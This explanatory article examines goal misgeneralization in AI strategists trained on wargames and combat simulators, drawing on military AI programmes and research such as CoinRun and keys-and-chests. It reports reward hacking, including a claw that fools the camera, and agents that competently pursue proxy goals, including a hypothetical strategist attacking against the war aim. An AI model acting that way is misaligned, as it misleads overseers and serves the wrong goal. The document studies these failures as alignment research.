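# Goal Misgeneralization from Wargame and Simulation Training to Real War

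## How an AI strategist learns from simulated campaigns

An AI strategist is an AI system that proposes or chooses courses of action for a military campaign. Developers can train such a system on simulated campaigns, in which software calculates the results of each decision and returns a score. The score stands in for the war aim, which is the political result a government fights for, including the losses, expense and limits it accepts. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training correctly rewarded.

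Suppose a government wants to reopen a strait to shipping without sacrificing more than it can justify at home, and the simulator rewards exactly that. If the strait reopens in every simulated campaign once the enemy fleet is sunk, an AI strategist that has learned to sink fleets scores as well as one that has learned to reopen straits. The two goals require different actions in a war where the enemy would withdraw under an agreement, or where mines would keep the strait closed long after the last warship sank. There is no known public record of a simulation-trained AI system commanding a real campaign, so any account of how one would behave in war is a projection from much simpler experiments and from military history.

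### Wargames, combat simulations and game engines

In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing sides in a simulated war and face the consequences. The players are usually people. Global 21, the largest game in the US Naval War College's history, had over 700 of them and ran for nine days of 20 hours each. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes the college's traditional method, in which players write orders, adjudicators carry them out as subordinate commanders, experts decide the outcome of each fight, and the game advances one turn. In Global 21, simulation tools took over part of the adjudication by determining which of certain ships each side could find and track. In March 2026 the US Air Force ran a smaller game of the same type, with more than 150 participants and six moves of 24 game-hours each (Jamison, 2026, *Air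 Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*). Both services used AI to analyse the play, but neither needed it as a player. A game on this scale yields one campaign in a week or two.

A computer combat simulation stores the positions, strengths and weapons of both sides as data, and it can use rules in its code instead of adjudicators to determine who detects whom, who hits and who survives. Command Professional Edition, which Marine Corps University offers online to service members, covers engagements from the end of the Second World War to the near future, mostly at the tactical and operational scale. People also play it against one another, so it is both a wargame and a simulator (the software that computes the results of each decision). Atlatl, from the Naval Postgraduate School, is far simpler. Its units fight on a board of hexagons, and its developers deliberately kept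 the combat rules crude so that AI experiments run quickly.

Game engines, which come from the video-game industry, handle movement, terrain and collisions in three dimensions, and a developer adds the soldiers and weapons. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype planning aid for US Army squads that uses the Unity engine and RIDE, a military simulation package. The simulated squads fight over a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. The terrain is lifelike, but the fighting is much less realistic because soldiers cannot scout ahead, take cover inside buildings or call for artillery.

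### One round of training

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a score. Black and Darken (2025) give enough detail in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* to follow one round of this process in a system they built on Atlatl.

To set up the scenario for each round, the software generates a board of 10 by 10 hexagons, gives each side six or nine units, and places one or two cities. If the forces are unequal, it places the cities on the weaker side's half. A game lasts 40 phases, and one side moves in each phase.

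The system's learning component is a "manager" that directs three units and has no piece of its own on the board. At each decision, it receives an observation of the board as a stack of 17 coarse, seven-by-seven grids. These show where its own units are, where the other managers are heading, the health and type of all units, the terrain, and who holds each city. The grids always show where the enemy units are. One grid gives the phase of the game and another gives the running score, neither of which a real commander can look up.

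The policy, the learned rule for choosing actions from observations, then picks one of 49 objective areas on the map. The manager's units head there under fixed scripts and attack whatever comes within range on the way. The manager makes its next decision only when all its surviving units have arrived. The policy therefore determines where and when to fight, the decisions where a war aim would matter most, while conventional code handles how the units fight.

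Atlatl moves the pieces and computes the damage. Every unit starts with 100 points of strength. Blue, the side whose score counts, gains a point for each point of damage it does and loses a point for each it suffers. A unit that falls below 50 leaves the game, and its remaining points go to the other side. The side that holds a city gets 24 points a phase if it is the only city, or 12 points for each city held if there are two. Holding every city for a whole game would bring 960 points and destroying a six-unit enemy would bring 600, so territory and attrition count for comparable amounts in the score.

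The number that drives the learning differs a little from this game score. In simplified form it is:

reward = max(score − penalty, 0) × (current strength ÷ original strength) + final bonus

The 25-point penalty applies when a manager picks the same objective area as another. The multiplier favours managers that keep their forces alive. Black and Darken added the final bonus, also 25 points, because they had found that it discourages units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn. Since the reward cannot fall below zero, a manager that loses slightly more than it gains gets zero, the same as one that loses everything.

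Next comes the update. Black and Darken used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates, for each action open to it, the total reward that will follow. That total discounts the future:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number below 1. They set γ to 0.93, so a reward ten decisions later counts for about half as much. At each decision, the software stores the observation s, the action a, the reward r and the next observation s′. Every four steps it draws 64 of these records at random and adjusts the network so that its estimate Q(s, a) moves closer to r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Only the reward reflects the designers' purpose in this calculation, so cities, casualties and war aims affect the network only through it.

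Then the next episode begins. At first the system chooses all its actions at random, and the random share falls steadily to 1% during training. Training cycles through ten scenarios until the manager has taken 10 million steps. Black and Darken repeated the training with five random seeds, each with its own set of scenarios. Performance was still improving in every run when training ended.

### Self-play, and why real wars cannot replace it

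Black and Darken's managers learned against one scripted opponent. In self-play, the opponent is another copy of the learning system, often an earlier one. The opponent therefore improves along with the policy, and developers don't need records of human play or an expert to script the enemy. A plan that wins by a trick tends to stop winning once the opposing copy learns to counter it. However, the policy meets only enemies that the training process can generate under the simulator's rules, so it never faces one who keeps fighting for reasons the simulator leaves out.

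Game theorists do something related when they compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. G2Xchange, which tracks US government contracting, reposted a small-business research solicitation for military planners of this type. The goal is to find approximate equilibria for large zero-sum games (where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss) with imperfect information. The solicitation's stated reason for avoiding standard machine learning is that it often needs massive labelled datasets, and none exist for future conflicts. The zero-sum assumption suits poker better than a war in which both governments would prefer a truce to another year of fighting.

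Self-play makes up for the missing data by generating more games than anyone could collect from people. A pair of games in Marine Corps University's human tournament takes three to four hours, so a million pairs played one after another, around the clock, would take some 340 to 460 years. Black and Darken ran about 1.5 million games just to test their finished agents. Corbett ran his simulator at 50 times normal speed, so 3.8 hours of training on a single desktop machine covered roughly 190 hours of simulated ground combat.

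Real wars would be unsuitable training data even if there were more of them. The update depends on comparing different actions from similar positions, but the historical record holds only the choices commanders made, and nobody can rerun a war with one decision changed. Exploration is an even bigger problem. Black and Darken's system spent its first 10,000 steps collecting almost purely random experience before it learned anything, and no army can open a campaign that way. A strategist of this type therefore learns practically everything it knows about war from the simulator's code and scoring.

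### Language models that use a simulator

A language model has already learned from a huge body of text, including a good deal about war, before its first simulated campaign. Developers can then connect it to a simulator in two ways.

In the first case, the model uses the simulator as a tool. It drafts a plan, runs it through the simulator, receives the projected losses and movements, and revises. Its weights don't change, so a misleading result spoils that plan but need not affect the next one. Repeated revision still puts some pressure on the model's plans to fit whatever the simulator happens to reward. A model that tries a hundred variants and submits the one with the highest score has also optimised against the simulator, within a single session.

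In the second arrangement, developers train the model further on the results. The simulator's score changes the model's weights, through much the same loop as in Atlatl, so a habit that earned points in simulation carries over into every later plan. This is the arrangement in which the model itself could learn a wrong goal.

Corbett's prototype has the same split but uses no language model. Its simulation mode plays back the squad leader's plan to show the leader movement times and likely engagement ranges, but nothing learns from the playback. Its generation mode trains a new agent on simulated outcomes for the mission at hand, in the hours before the squad sets out.

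Sometimes AI replaces the simulator. Students and instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff College built an AI agent that predicted the outcomes of courses of action from written prompts. According to DVIDS's *More than a buzzword*, a US military news report, 32 students completed nine turns in one day, compared with an average of about two in dice-driven games. The faster pace doesn't show whether the outcomes resembled those of real war.

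### What armed forces have in late 2026

The broadest declared effort is the AI strategy of the US Department of War (2026), called the Department of Defense until late 2025. Secretary Pete Hegseth issued it in a memorandum on 9 January 2026. It has seven "Pace-Setting Projects", with first demonstrations due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it). Another, Ender's Foundry, is to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback loops that link simulation to development and to operations. Its name recalls *Ender's Game*, the novel about a boy who trains for command on simulated battles.

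The Department of War's public announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, has the same two descriptions. The department does not disclose in either text whether any agent trains on simulated outcomes. A loop between simulation and operations could mean that engineers correct the simulator with field data, planners test their options in it, or agents learn from it. Ender's Foundry would train AI strategists only in the last case.

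Agent Network followed in June. Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, while people keep authority over targeting decisions. As described, the system proposes courses of action, so it is an AI strategist in the sense used here, though there is no clear sign that it learned from simulated campaigns.

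Hegseth also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment. He told it to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney (2026) writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the services' existing process for authorising software on their networks takes three to six months or longer. To meet the deadline, the services would have to shorten that process, and testing is an obvious place to save time.

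Thunderforge, another US project, supports planning for whole theatres of war. Corbett says it combines large language models with battle management systems but does not mention training on simulated outcomes. His account is too brief to show whether the system tests its plans in a simulator.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025. The staff tried language models as referees, assistants to players, scenario writers and players controlling a faction. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that a game played by AI alone had a coherent story but critical procedural failures, and that the models followed the rules better once the staff supplied them in a structured format. The staff changed the models' inputs but reported no training on the results of the games.

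Marine Corps University scheduled a tournament of people against an AI opponent for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The players, mostly service members, face the AI in Command Professional Edition. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, lists two scenarios, a duel between carrier strike groups and a drone-swarm fight, and says final standings depend on each player's best scores. The opponent comes from Strategy Robot. *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* (Simonite, 2019) reported that Tuomas Sandholm, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, founded the company in 2018 to adapt his laboratory's game-playing technology for government use. That technology included Libratus, a program that beat four top poker players in 2017.

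*Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Marine Corps officials call the AI "not a scripted computer opponent" and credit it with "computational game-theory techniques". By their account, it generates, evaluates and adapts courses of action as the game unfolds, so it at least weighs plans during play. They did not say whether it had also been trained on earlier simulated games, so even an impressive performance against the Marines would not by itself show what reinforcement learning can do.

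### How well learned agents fight

Machine-learning agents have reached expert or superhuman level in Go, StarCraft and Dota 2. A match of Dota 2, a team battle game, has about 20,000 time steps in which a player can act, compared with roughly 150 moves in a game of Go. An article about these victories on War on the Rocks, a defence-commentary site, argues that AI players' advantage in strategy games must lie in command and control, because they command the same units as people, with the same information and resources. It adds that the same advantage could matter in war.

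Black and Darken wrote in December 2025 that reinforcement learning had yet to surpass human players or hard-coded agents in combat simulations for wargaming. They reported that it works well on small problems but often does poorly on larger ones, because the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the size of the battle. Their own agents that controlled units directly had succeeded on boards of up to 5 by 5 hexagons, but on the 10 by 10 board such agents averaged −603 points against the scripted opponent. The script averaged −0.9 against itself.

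The hybrid, with its learned manager and scripted units, averaged 490. A learned manager can therefore beat a script when scripted units do the fighting. The results varied widely, with averages for the five seeds ranging from 13 to 692. Black and Darken tested each manager on the scenario seed it had trained on, against the opponent it had trained against, and no human played. The results show that the manager learned those battles, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar map or against a cleverer enemy.

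Corbett's later work, from November 2026, supports the same conclusion at a much smaller scale. He gave a squad of about ten soldiers the task of destroying an enemy squad of the same size, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. The rewards levelled off in just under four hours, within his six-hour limit for a usable planning tool, but the squad never destroyed its enemy. Four variations on the training settings also failed. He now proposes to start from the leader's plan and use reinforcement learning to improve it, but has not tested this yet.

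In Corbett's baseline run, the squad averaged a reward of 7.75 with no enemy killed and no soldier lost. The only item on his list of rewards that could account for this is the 0.002 per decision for moving closer to the enemy. If each of the 5,000 steps in an episode includes a decision, approaching alone can yield up to 10. Destroying the enemy squad by killing its ten soldiers yields 9.5 and ends the episode. Corbett attributes the failure to training that settled too early on locally good paths. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that approaching without fighting brought almost as much reward as winning. The only one of his five runs with any enemy kills was the one in which he had removed the reward terms for individual kills and losses.

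## What goal misgeneralization is, and how it differs from a bad score or a bad simulator

Corbett's squad may have never destroyed its enemy because it was rewarded for moving closer. If so, it did roughly what its scoring rule rewarded, and the rule was at fault. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns the wrong goal from a scoring rule that is right throughout training.

### The definition

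Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Suppose developers train an agent to maximise a reward R, and then its environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little of R because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioral objective. In a campaign, R might be the score for reopening a strait and R′ the score for sinking ships. In their best-known example, a video-game agent learned to play on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent mostly kept running to the far end.

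Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization more plainly in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, as a case where a system's capabilities generalise successfully but its goal does not generalise as desired. Their paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the training feedback was correct, meaning that every score the system received was right for what it had done. The feedback was still underspecified, because it fitted more than one goal and did not determine which one the system learned.

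*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that this can happen even when training works perfectly. The proof uses two objectives, U and Ũ, that have exactly the same best policies in every training situation. In at least one situation outside training, however, every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. An agent that pursues Ũ well everywhere also behaves optimally for U in training, so a process that checks only for optimal behaviour in training may produce this agent as readily as the intended one. The proof gives no estimate of how often this would occur.

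Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in a new environment, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not elsewhere. These conditions are not sufficient, because which goal the system learns also depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to pick up some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to favour proxies that rest on simpler features or that are rewarded more often. In a simulated campaign to reopen a strait, enemy ships are sunk one at a time throughout, but the strait reopens only once, near the end. By their reasoning, sinking ships would be the easier goal to learn, though nobody has run that experiment.

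Some current combat agents may not have had varied enough training for goal misgeneralization to occur. When the training environment is too narrow, reinforcement learning tends to produce memorised sequences of actions, which break down in a new situation. Black and Darken's managers might fight badly on an unfamiliar map, which would be a capability failure whatever their goal.

### Three gaps between a war aim and conduct in war

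An AI strategist can depart from a government's war aim because the scoring rule does not match the aim, the simulator does not match the world, or the learned goal does not match the scoring rule. Only the last is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. Variations of the strait example can produce each mismatch.

Suppose developers train an AI strategist on a **bad score**, one that awards points for each enemy warship sunk and nothing for reopening the strait. The strategist sinks the fleet and scores highly, but mines keep merchant ships in port. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match what its designers actually prefer, and uses "reward hacking" for cases where a system gains high reward by exploiting the fault. The paper recounts an experiment in which people rewarded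 a simulated claw for grabbing a ball. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. A more realistic simulator would not remove this kind of failure. The failure is already present in training, so developers can find it by comparing the highest-scoring simulated campaigns with the war aim.

**A bad simulator.** Suppose instead that the score rewards reopening the strait, but simulated minesweepers clear a channel in two days and real ones need two months. The AI strategist sends a convoy through on the third day and loses ships. When reports of mines come in, it holds back the next convoy and asks for more minesweepers, so its choices still serve the war aim. The two-day clearance is a simulator artifact, a regularity that exists only because of how developers built the software. If they correct the clearance time and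 rerun the original plan, it fails in the simulator too.

**A wrong learned goal.** In this case, the score rewards reopening the strait and the simulated mines behave realistically. The simulator could represent an enemy who withdraws under an agreement, but no training scenario included one, and every simulated fleet fought until it sank. In the real war, the enemy offers to withdraw, but the AI strategist recommends an attack and plans it skilfully. The attack sinks most of the fleet, the survivors lay mines, and the strait stays closed. The skill of the attack rules out a capability failure. The training score for this war would be near zero, which rules out reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction, that a system exploiting a misspecified reward scores highly on it, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

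*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) turns this comparison into a test with four outcomes. The test applies to a policy that earned high reward in training and then enters a new environment without retraining.

| Behaviour in the new environment | Score on the original reward | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | Not needed | Capability failure |
| Competent and wanted | High or low | Aligned behaviour |
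| Competent and unwanted | High | Misspecified score |
| Competent and unwanted | Low | Goal misgeneralization |

Whether people want a behaviour has to be judged separately from how it scores. For example, an AI strategist might accept a favourable truce that its scoring rule gave no points for. The government would be delighted with the truce even though the AI scored badly.

The gaps can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) points out that developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may also generalise undesirably. A simulator artifact can also cause a system to learn the wrong goal. If the software deletes all mines once the enemy fleet is gone, sinking the fleet always reopens the strait in simulation, so training can't distinguish between the two goals. Correcting the software afterwards does not change a policy that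 has finished training.

Ngo and colleagues explain why it matters whether a policy's predictions or its goals are wrong. They describe a policy that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the results of each action and one that estimates how valuable those results are. Better predictions make the policy more competent, but if its estimates of value are systematically wrong, that competence can make matters worse by helping it reach the wrong outcome more efficiently. For example, if an AI strategist had wrongly learned to value sinking fleets, an army that responded by paying for a more realistic simulator could end up with a strategist that sinks them faster.

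Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one risks only accidents. The difference is smaller in war, where incompetence alone can lose an army. But a staff officer would probably spot a clumsy plan sooner than a well-made plan for the wrong objective.

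### Why a good win rate can hide the wrong goal

An invented example shows how training can select the wrong policy even when the scoring rule correctly records success or failure in every scenario. "Success" means that the policy achieved the war aim. A scenario is "distinguishing" if the proxy goal and the war aim require different actions, and "ordinary" if they do not.

One policy pursues the war aim and succeeds in 90% of all scenarios, ordinary and distinguishing alike. Another simply destroys enemy forces. It succeeds in 93% of ordinary scenarios and in no distinguishing ones. If d is the share of distinguishing scenarios, its overall success rate is:

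success rate = 0.93 × (1 − d)

| Share of distinguishing scenarios | Policy that pursues the war aim | Policy that destroys enemy forces |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 93% |
| 1% | 90% | 92.07% |
| about 3.2% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 83.7% |
| 40% | 90% | 55.8% |

If 1% of training scenarios are distinguishing, a training process that selects for the average score will favour the force-destroying policy by about two points. It will favour the other policy once the distinguishing share, d, exceeds 1 − 0.90/0.93, or about 3.2%. If 40% of real situations are distinguishing, the force-destroying policy succeeds in 55.8% of all real situations and trails the other by 34 points. This reversal comes entirely from the different mix of situations, since both policies are the same in the simulator and the war.

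A policy with the wrong goal can do better in ordinary scenarios than one with the right goal when training time and computing power are limited. An ideal learner would beat both policies by destroying enemy forces where that works and doing something else where it doesn't, but limited training doesn't reliably produce one. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with limited experience or computation often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy. Destroying forces is a narrower task than achieving a political result, so a policy that does nothing else could plausibly get very good at it.

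The more a proxy helps in ordinary fighting, the larger the share of distinguishing scenarios developers must include in training before pursuing the proxy lowers the average score. If the force-destroying policy succeeded in 90.5% of ordinary scenarios, the break-even share would be only about 0.6%. If it succeeded in 99%, the break-even share would be about 9%.

Suppose an evaluator runs both policies through 1,000 new scenarios drawn from the same mix as the training scenarios. The force-destroying policy wins about 921 and the war-aim policy about 900. The force-destroying policy's 79 or so losses include all ten distinguishing scenarios, but these can't be told apart from the 69 ordinary defeats in the total. If the evaluator sorted the results by scenario type, they would see that the force-destroying policy won none of the ten and the war-aim policy won about nine. But to sort them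 this way, the evaluator must already suspect that the policy is pursuing the destruction of enemy forces. A smaller test, with a random sample of 100 scenarios, has about a 37% chance of including no distinguishing ones.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this type. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The paper scales total reward to run from 0 to 1 and assumes that training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. In a distinguishing situation, some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than C. If α ≤ ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best possible true reward there by more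 than βC.

A policy that ignores 1% of situations can lose at most 1% of the available reward, so a training process that tolerates errors of that size may never correct it. In the invented example, β is 0.4 and the loss in a distinguishing scenario is 0.9, so the shortfall is 0.36. This matches the 36 points by which the force-destroying policy trails an ideal policy that combines the strengths of both. The theorem does not require the proxy to have an advantage in ordinary scenarios. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax regret training, which concentrates on the situations where a policy falls furthest short of the ideal.

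Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires a "low" reward but does not say how low. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) address the broader problem that theoretical work on misaligned AI often measures a result against the best possible one, even though a result can fall short of the best and still be beneficial. They suggest comparing the result instead with a baseline value, which is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. An AI strategist with a 55.8% success rate does harm if human planners alone would succeed in 70% of the real situations, but despite its wrong goal it still helps if they would succeed in only half.

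Marklund and colleagues use "catastrophic" only for much larger losses, which they measure by how far the result falls from the baseline towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the baseline, but it doesn't cause a catastrophe. Losses in war vary just as widely, but a missed truce and a destroyed city each count as one failure in a success rate.

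### When the score is right in simulation and wrong in war

The invented example assumes that the scoring rule is right in every scenario, including those that never came up in training. Real scoring rules are less reliable. Suppose the software counts the strait as open whenever no enemy warship is within 50 miles. In every simulated campaign, merchant ships return as soon as the warships leave, so the score is correct. In the real war, the warships leave but mines and nervous insurers keep merchant ships in port for months, and the software would still give full marks for opening the strait.

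Researchers disagree about what to call a failure in which the score was correct on the training data but rewards the wrong behavior in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues would call it reward misspecification, because the score is still high in the new situation. They remark that a designer's proxy can work well in training and fail elsewhere, with results similar to goal misgeneralization. By the criterion in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the failure does count as goal misgeneralization, because all the feedback on the training data was correct.

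Ngo accepts that his four-way test becomes blurred when a policy moves from simulation to the real world, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward to the new setting. An "open" strait could mean that one tanker has passed or that traffic is back to its pre-war level, and training in the simulator never required a choice between them. He therefore suggests classifying a failure by its main cause. Alignment researchers call it outer misalignment if the main cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner misalignment if it was inductive biases, which affect what the policy learns from the reward. One way to make this precise is to ask how far developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. In the 50-mile case, a perfect formula would have produced exactly the same training scores, so the training rewards can't have been the cause.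 Ngo calls the classification rough, since rewards and biases both contribute to everything a policy does.

An online post, *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, goes further, arguing that if the training process optimised successfully, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer failure. By analogy with human evolution, it treats birth control as an outer failure, presumably because the drives that served reproduction evolved in a world without it. The numerical example gives this view some support. At 1% distinguishing scenarios, training correctly selected the policy with the higher score, and the developers chose the mix of scenarios.

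Leong (2024), in *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, thinks the dispute goes away once people decide how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process. People feel that training should teach a narrow system obvious limits, such as not kidnapping anyone, without a separate entry in the reward, but they expect the reward to cover those limits for a system that can do almost anything. An AI strategist fits neither case neatly, since its task is military but its recommendations can affect nearly everything a government cares about. A defence ministry would have to divide the responsibility anyway if one contractor wrote the scoring rule and another wrote the scenarios.

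Failures are even harder to classify when a model is trained on human ratings. *Goal Misgeneralization* lists InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human ratings to follow instructions, as an unclear case. The model competently answered questions its developers did not want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Classifying that failure requires knowing how the raters would have scored such answers, which they may never have seen. The same problem would arise if officers rated an AI strategist's plans and the war then required a plan unlike any they had rated.

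Whichever label is right for the 50-mile rule, rewriting the formula is not enough to repair the policy, because the new formula would give the same scores in every existing scenario and training would produce the same policy again. Developers would also have to add scenarios in which the strait stays closed after the fleet has gone, and score them correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in situations that distinguish between goals, but concede that in practice reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

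### Whether a policy can have a goal

Some readers will object to the idea of a learned goal because a policy is a mathematical function from observations to actions. Black and Darken's network, for example, only estimates a number for each possible objective area, and nothing in its design is labelled as an aim. On this view, saying that the system wants to destroy the enemy is about as accurate as saying that a thermostat wants the room warm.

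Researchers usually attribute goals to an AI based on its behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* adopts the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had a goal when this helps predict what it will do. The system doesn't need to have an internal goal or desire. If we say that an AI strategist has learned the goal of sinking ships, we predict that it will recommend an attack even when the enemy offers to withdraw and the withdrawal would reopen the strait. We can test that prediction by simulating such an offer.

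This reply needs a restriction, because some reward function makes any behaviour optimal, including a fleet sailing in circles. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system did. On one explanation the system is an "agent" that pursues some reward R. On the other it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule d without pursuing anything:

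p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules

Here η is the weight that each reward or rule has before anyone sees the behaviour. A policy has misgeneralized if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and the agent explanation makes its behaviour more probable, on average, than the device explanation does. Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small grid where the policy had to reach a target square. They calculated a probability above 99.9% that a policy was an agent when it walked reliably to the target's old position, and about 7% when it got stuck after starting from a new square.

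They acknowledge that good starting weights are hard to choose, that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and that it does not naturally fit systems with several agents. All of these problems would arise in a simulated war. Attributing a goal to an AI strategist would therefore remain an informal judgement based on its choices.

There is some evidence that learned behaviour is orderly enough for such judgements. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a single score for each agent, calculated the scores from three-quarters of the data, and used them to predict which object the agent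 would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, which would be unlikely if the agents had no stable preferences. The training had not required consistent choices between these objects. Mazes are very different from military campaigns, but the result is evidence against the idea that observers merely read goals into an agent's behaviour outside training.

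Even consistent behaviour usually fits several goals. An AI strategist that attacks a withdrawing fleet might be trying to sink ships, gain a favourable balance of forces or control the sea, and we could tell which only by testing it in further scenarios.

Ngo and colleagues also use a stronger sense of "goal", in which a policy has an internally represented goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. They leave open how far existing networks do this, although there are hints of the necessary parts. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo cites a DeepMind system for the shooting game Quake III with neurons that activated when the opponents took its flag. A policy that plans towards a represented outcome might keep pursuing it by methods, and at a scale, that never appeared in training, and a record of past choices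 is a much weaker basis for predicting that behaviour.

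## What experiments have found about learned goals

Researchers test which goal a system has learned by training it in a setting where two goals require the same actions, then changing the setting so that the goals require different actions. They have tested systems that play simple video games, walk through mazes or answer multiple-choice questions, so the results are better evidence about how training shapes a system's goals than about how an AI strategist would fight.

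### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, the video game mentioned earlier, on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of each level, and reaching it earned 10 points. Nothing else earned any. When the researchers put the coin in random places in test levels, the agents still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but they kept running to the far end. They weren't completely indifferent to the coin, since they missed it less often than agents would if it were invisible and they could only hit it by accident.

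The agent might have learned to run right or to run to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which by building levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The agent had two parts, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. The two parts had therefore learned different proxy goals, neither of which was the coin. Developers who used the critic's estimates to infer the agent's goal would have mispredicted what it was going to do. An AI strategist's estimates of how well a campaign is going could mislead developers in the same way.

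Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was correct, but the agent never had to distinguish the target's color from its shape to earn it. Whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on which of the two the designers wanted the agent to pursue.

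The keys-and-chests experiment is closer to a military problem, because the agent treats a means as an end. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

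This failure can be milder than the one in CoinRun, since an agent that opens the last chest late loses only time. But it shows that when a resource is scarce in training, an agent can learn to pursue it as a goal. Similarly, an AI strategist trained only on campaigns with too little ammunition might keep stockpiling it in a war where ammunition was plentiful and time was short.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar case in which the agent's own success creates the new situation. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which are worth no points, but each destroys the next monster that attacks. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and then played 200-step games. In the longer games it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting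 shields. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent that had trained on 200-step games.

The short games contained evidence about the right goal, because the agent ate some apples and was never rewarded for a shield. However, a preference for shields reduced the agent's reward so little over 25 steps that training did not remove it. A simulated campaign that stops at the last battle would similarly leave out the period after victory.

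The researchers designed most of these games to produce a failure, but one case in *Goal Misgeneralization* used an agent that other researchers had built to learn from watching others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. In training, it shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

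The same agent also showed a clear capability failure. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This did much less harm than skillfully following the wrong bot.

### Measuring what an agent prefers

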